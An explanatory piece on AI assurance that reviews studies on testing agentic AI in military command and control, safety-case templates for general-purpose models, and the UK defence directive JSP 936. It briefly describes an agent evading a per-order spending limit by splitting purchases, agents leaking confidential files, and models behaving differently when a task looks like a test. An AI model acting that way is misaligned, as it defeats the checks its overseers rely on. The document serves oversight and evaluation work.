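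American aviation regulators certify aircraft, engines and propellers, and consider software only as part of a specific aircraft. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue for the same emphasis in AI, on the "safe use of AI" over "safe AI". This fits the definition of an assurance claim, which has to state its conditions. A model's developer can still provide evidence that many customers need, such as how often the model ignores an instruction, but each customer has to work out what could happen in its own system as a result.

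### When the model acts

An AI *agent* is a model connected to tools and memory so that it can pursue a goal over many steps. In June 2026 the US Department of War announced a network of agents that will search military systems and present commanders with options. The department promised rigorous testing and oversight. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* asks whether current tests could support such a promise.

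The study took 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and supplemented them with about a dozen expert interviews. It identified eight assumptions that these practices make about the system under test and compared them with seven properties of agents, such as lasting memory and the freedom to choose sources. It found that agents weaken all eight assumptions. In the hypothetical examples below, the building manager has an agent that reads her email and orders supplies.

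| What established tests assume | How the manager's agent could undermine it |
|---|---|
| testers can set bounds on its behaviour | it combines actions in ways that nobody listed |
| testers can specify its inputs | it decides which websites and messages to read |
| its connections stay fixed | a colleague gives it access to the payroll |
| repeated trials are comparable | a small difference in the first step changes every later one |
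| evidence stays current | its memory grows after the test |
| its objective stays the same | it starts to favour speed over price |
| evidence about the parts holds for the whole | it and a second agent both order the same chairs |
| a person can supervise it | she approves fifty requests a day without reading them |

The study's evidence is limited. Its conclusions come mainly from reasoning about documents, not from trials in which tested agents later misbehaved. Secret or unwritten practice may already fill some of the gaps. The researchers chose their interviewees through personal contacts. They also report that the assumption of human supervision is under strain but do not assess how to support that supervision, although official promises often depend on it as a safeguard. Still, the lack of recorded failures so far does not make a method that assumes a fixed system suitable for a changing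 one.

The study finds no support for broad claims about how an agent will behave, but thinks that four kinds of narrower claim could succeed if the methods for them mature. For the manager's agent they might be:

- **A bounded mission:** the agent orders only from an approved catalogue and reads only one mailbox.
- **A constraint that a program enforces:** the payment system refuses any order above £500 that the manager has not approved.
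- **Correctness of the whole path:** the agent orders the right paper, and does so without opening anyone's private files on the way.
- **Known variation between runs:** in 300 runs of the same order, none goes wrong, so at most one in 100 does, with 95 per cent confidence.

The spending limit is a safety monitor in the dependability sense. It holds even if the agent has misunderstood everything, so the assessor can accept it without having any confidence in the model. But she should still look for defeaters. For example, an agent that places fifty orders of £499 spends £24,950 without breaking the limit, so the payment system needs to cap the monthly total as well.

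None of this shows that the agent orders sensible things. When it orders badly, the manager can rely on recovery, which Bloomfield and Rushby expect to be a major strategy for general-purpose AI. She can return unwanted paper, but she cannot recall a confidential file the agent has sent to a supplier. The agent therefore needs stronger safeguards on sending information than on buying supplies.

Frequent updates limit how much evidence experience can provide. If the agent completes 40 tasks a day and its supplier changes the model every fortnight, each version completes only 560 tasks. Even if none goes wrong, that record rules out only failure rates above about one in 187. A supplier with 1,000 such customers and no failures could rule out rates above about one in 187,000 over the same fortnight, which is an advantage of general-purpose systems. But that limit applies to the average across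 all customers' tasks, and the manager's tasks may be unusual. Tests before each release can add to the count, although a model may behave differently when a task looks like a test.

### Safety cases for general-purpose AI

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why traditional safety cases do not fit such models. Developers discover some abilities only after training or after release. Many tasks have no agreed right answer to mark the model against. The owner of an application may depend on another company's model, which can change without notice.

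One proposal is to use reusable templates, in which a developer chooses among types of claim, argument and evidence. Some claims are about what a model can or cannot do. An *inability* argument, for example, holds that a model is safe with respect to a particular harm because it lacks the skill to cause it. Developers can test this, but a model may fail the test only because the testers gave it poor instructions or tools. The claim may also stop being true as models improve, and the developer then has to rely on safeguards to argue that the model is safe.

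Where there is no agreed right answer, Lee and colleagues allow a comparative argument that the AI is no worse than what it replaces. One of their cases is a government system for evaluating tenders. Suppose two human panels choose the same winner in 80 per cent of tenders, and the AI agrees with a panel equally often. That supports a claim that the AI behaves much like a panel, but not that it is fair, because an AI trained on past decisions may have learned the panels' preference for familiar firms. The comparison also inherits any fault in the baseline, which may never have been certified.

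Lee and colleagues propose connecting the case to live measurements, having government bodies or accredited outsiders validate it, and keeping approved versions in a registry. This would make out-of-date cases easier to notice. But a template cannot strengthen weak evidence, and a neat case may make it look better than it is.

A company developing such a model could require a safety case before its own staff use the model, as well as before release, because an agent can do damage inside the company before customers have access to it. A review of that case would add more or less confidence depending on who carries it out and whether they can block the model's use or release.

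### Putting a directive into practice

*Beyond accuracy* (2026) reviews 37 British and EU documents on the assurance of AI, with a focus on public services that rely on information produced by AI. The documents call for testing and oversight, but leave important choices about measures, thresholds and methods to suppliers and public bodies. Two departments could therefore approve the same system on very different evidence and both comply.

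The British Ministry of Defence (MOD) acknowledges that its directive, *JSP 936 Part 1*, is ahead of the tools needed to apply it. The cover note describes the directive as in many ways an "aiming point or ideal end state". In *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (2026), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow use a structured interpretive review of the directive's requirements to identify eight areas of difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, the interaction between people and AI, and ethics. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they conclude that the directive is a foundation for governance but needs better methods, more guidance and more capable organisations. Their review can show which requirements are hard to interpret, but not how often real projects fail to meet them.

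JSP 936 may leave a team with much to interpret. For example, it calls for teams to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate" and to continue assurance whenever someone modifies a model, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. If a supplier can modify the model without notice, the team first has to discover the change. The team could give the system the same 50 tasks every morning and compare the results. This check has a 92 per cent chance of revealing a change on the first day if the change spoils one task in 20, but only a 5 per cent chance if it spoils one in 1,000. A contract would protect the team better if it obliged the supplier to announce every change and to keep the old version running until the team has tested the new one.
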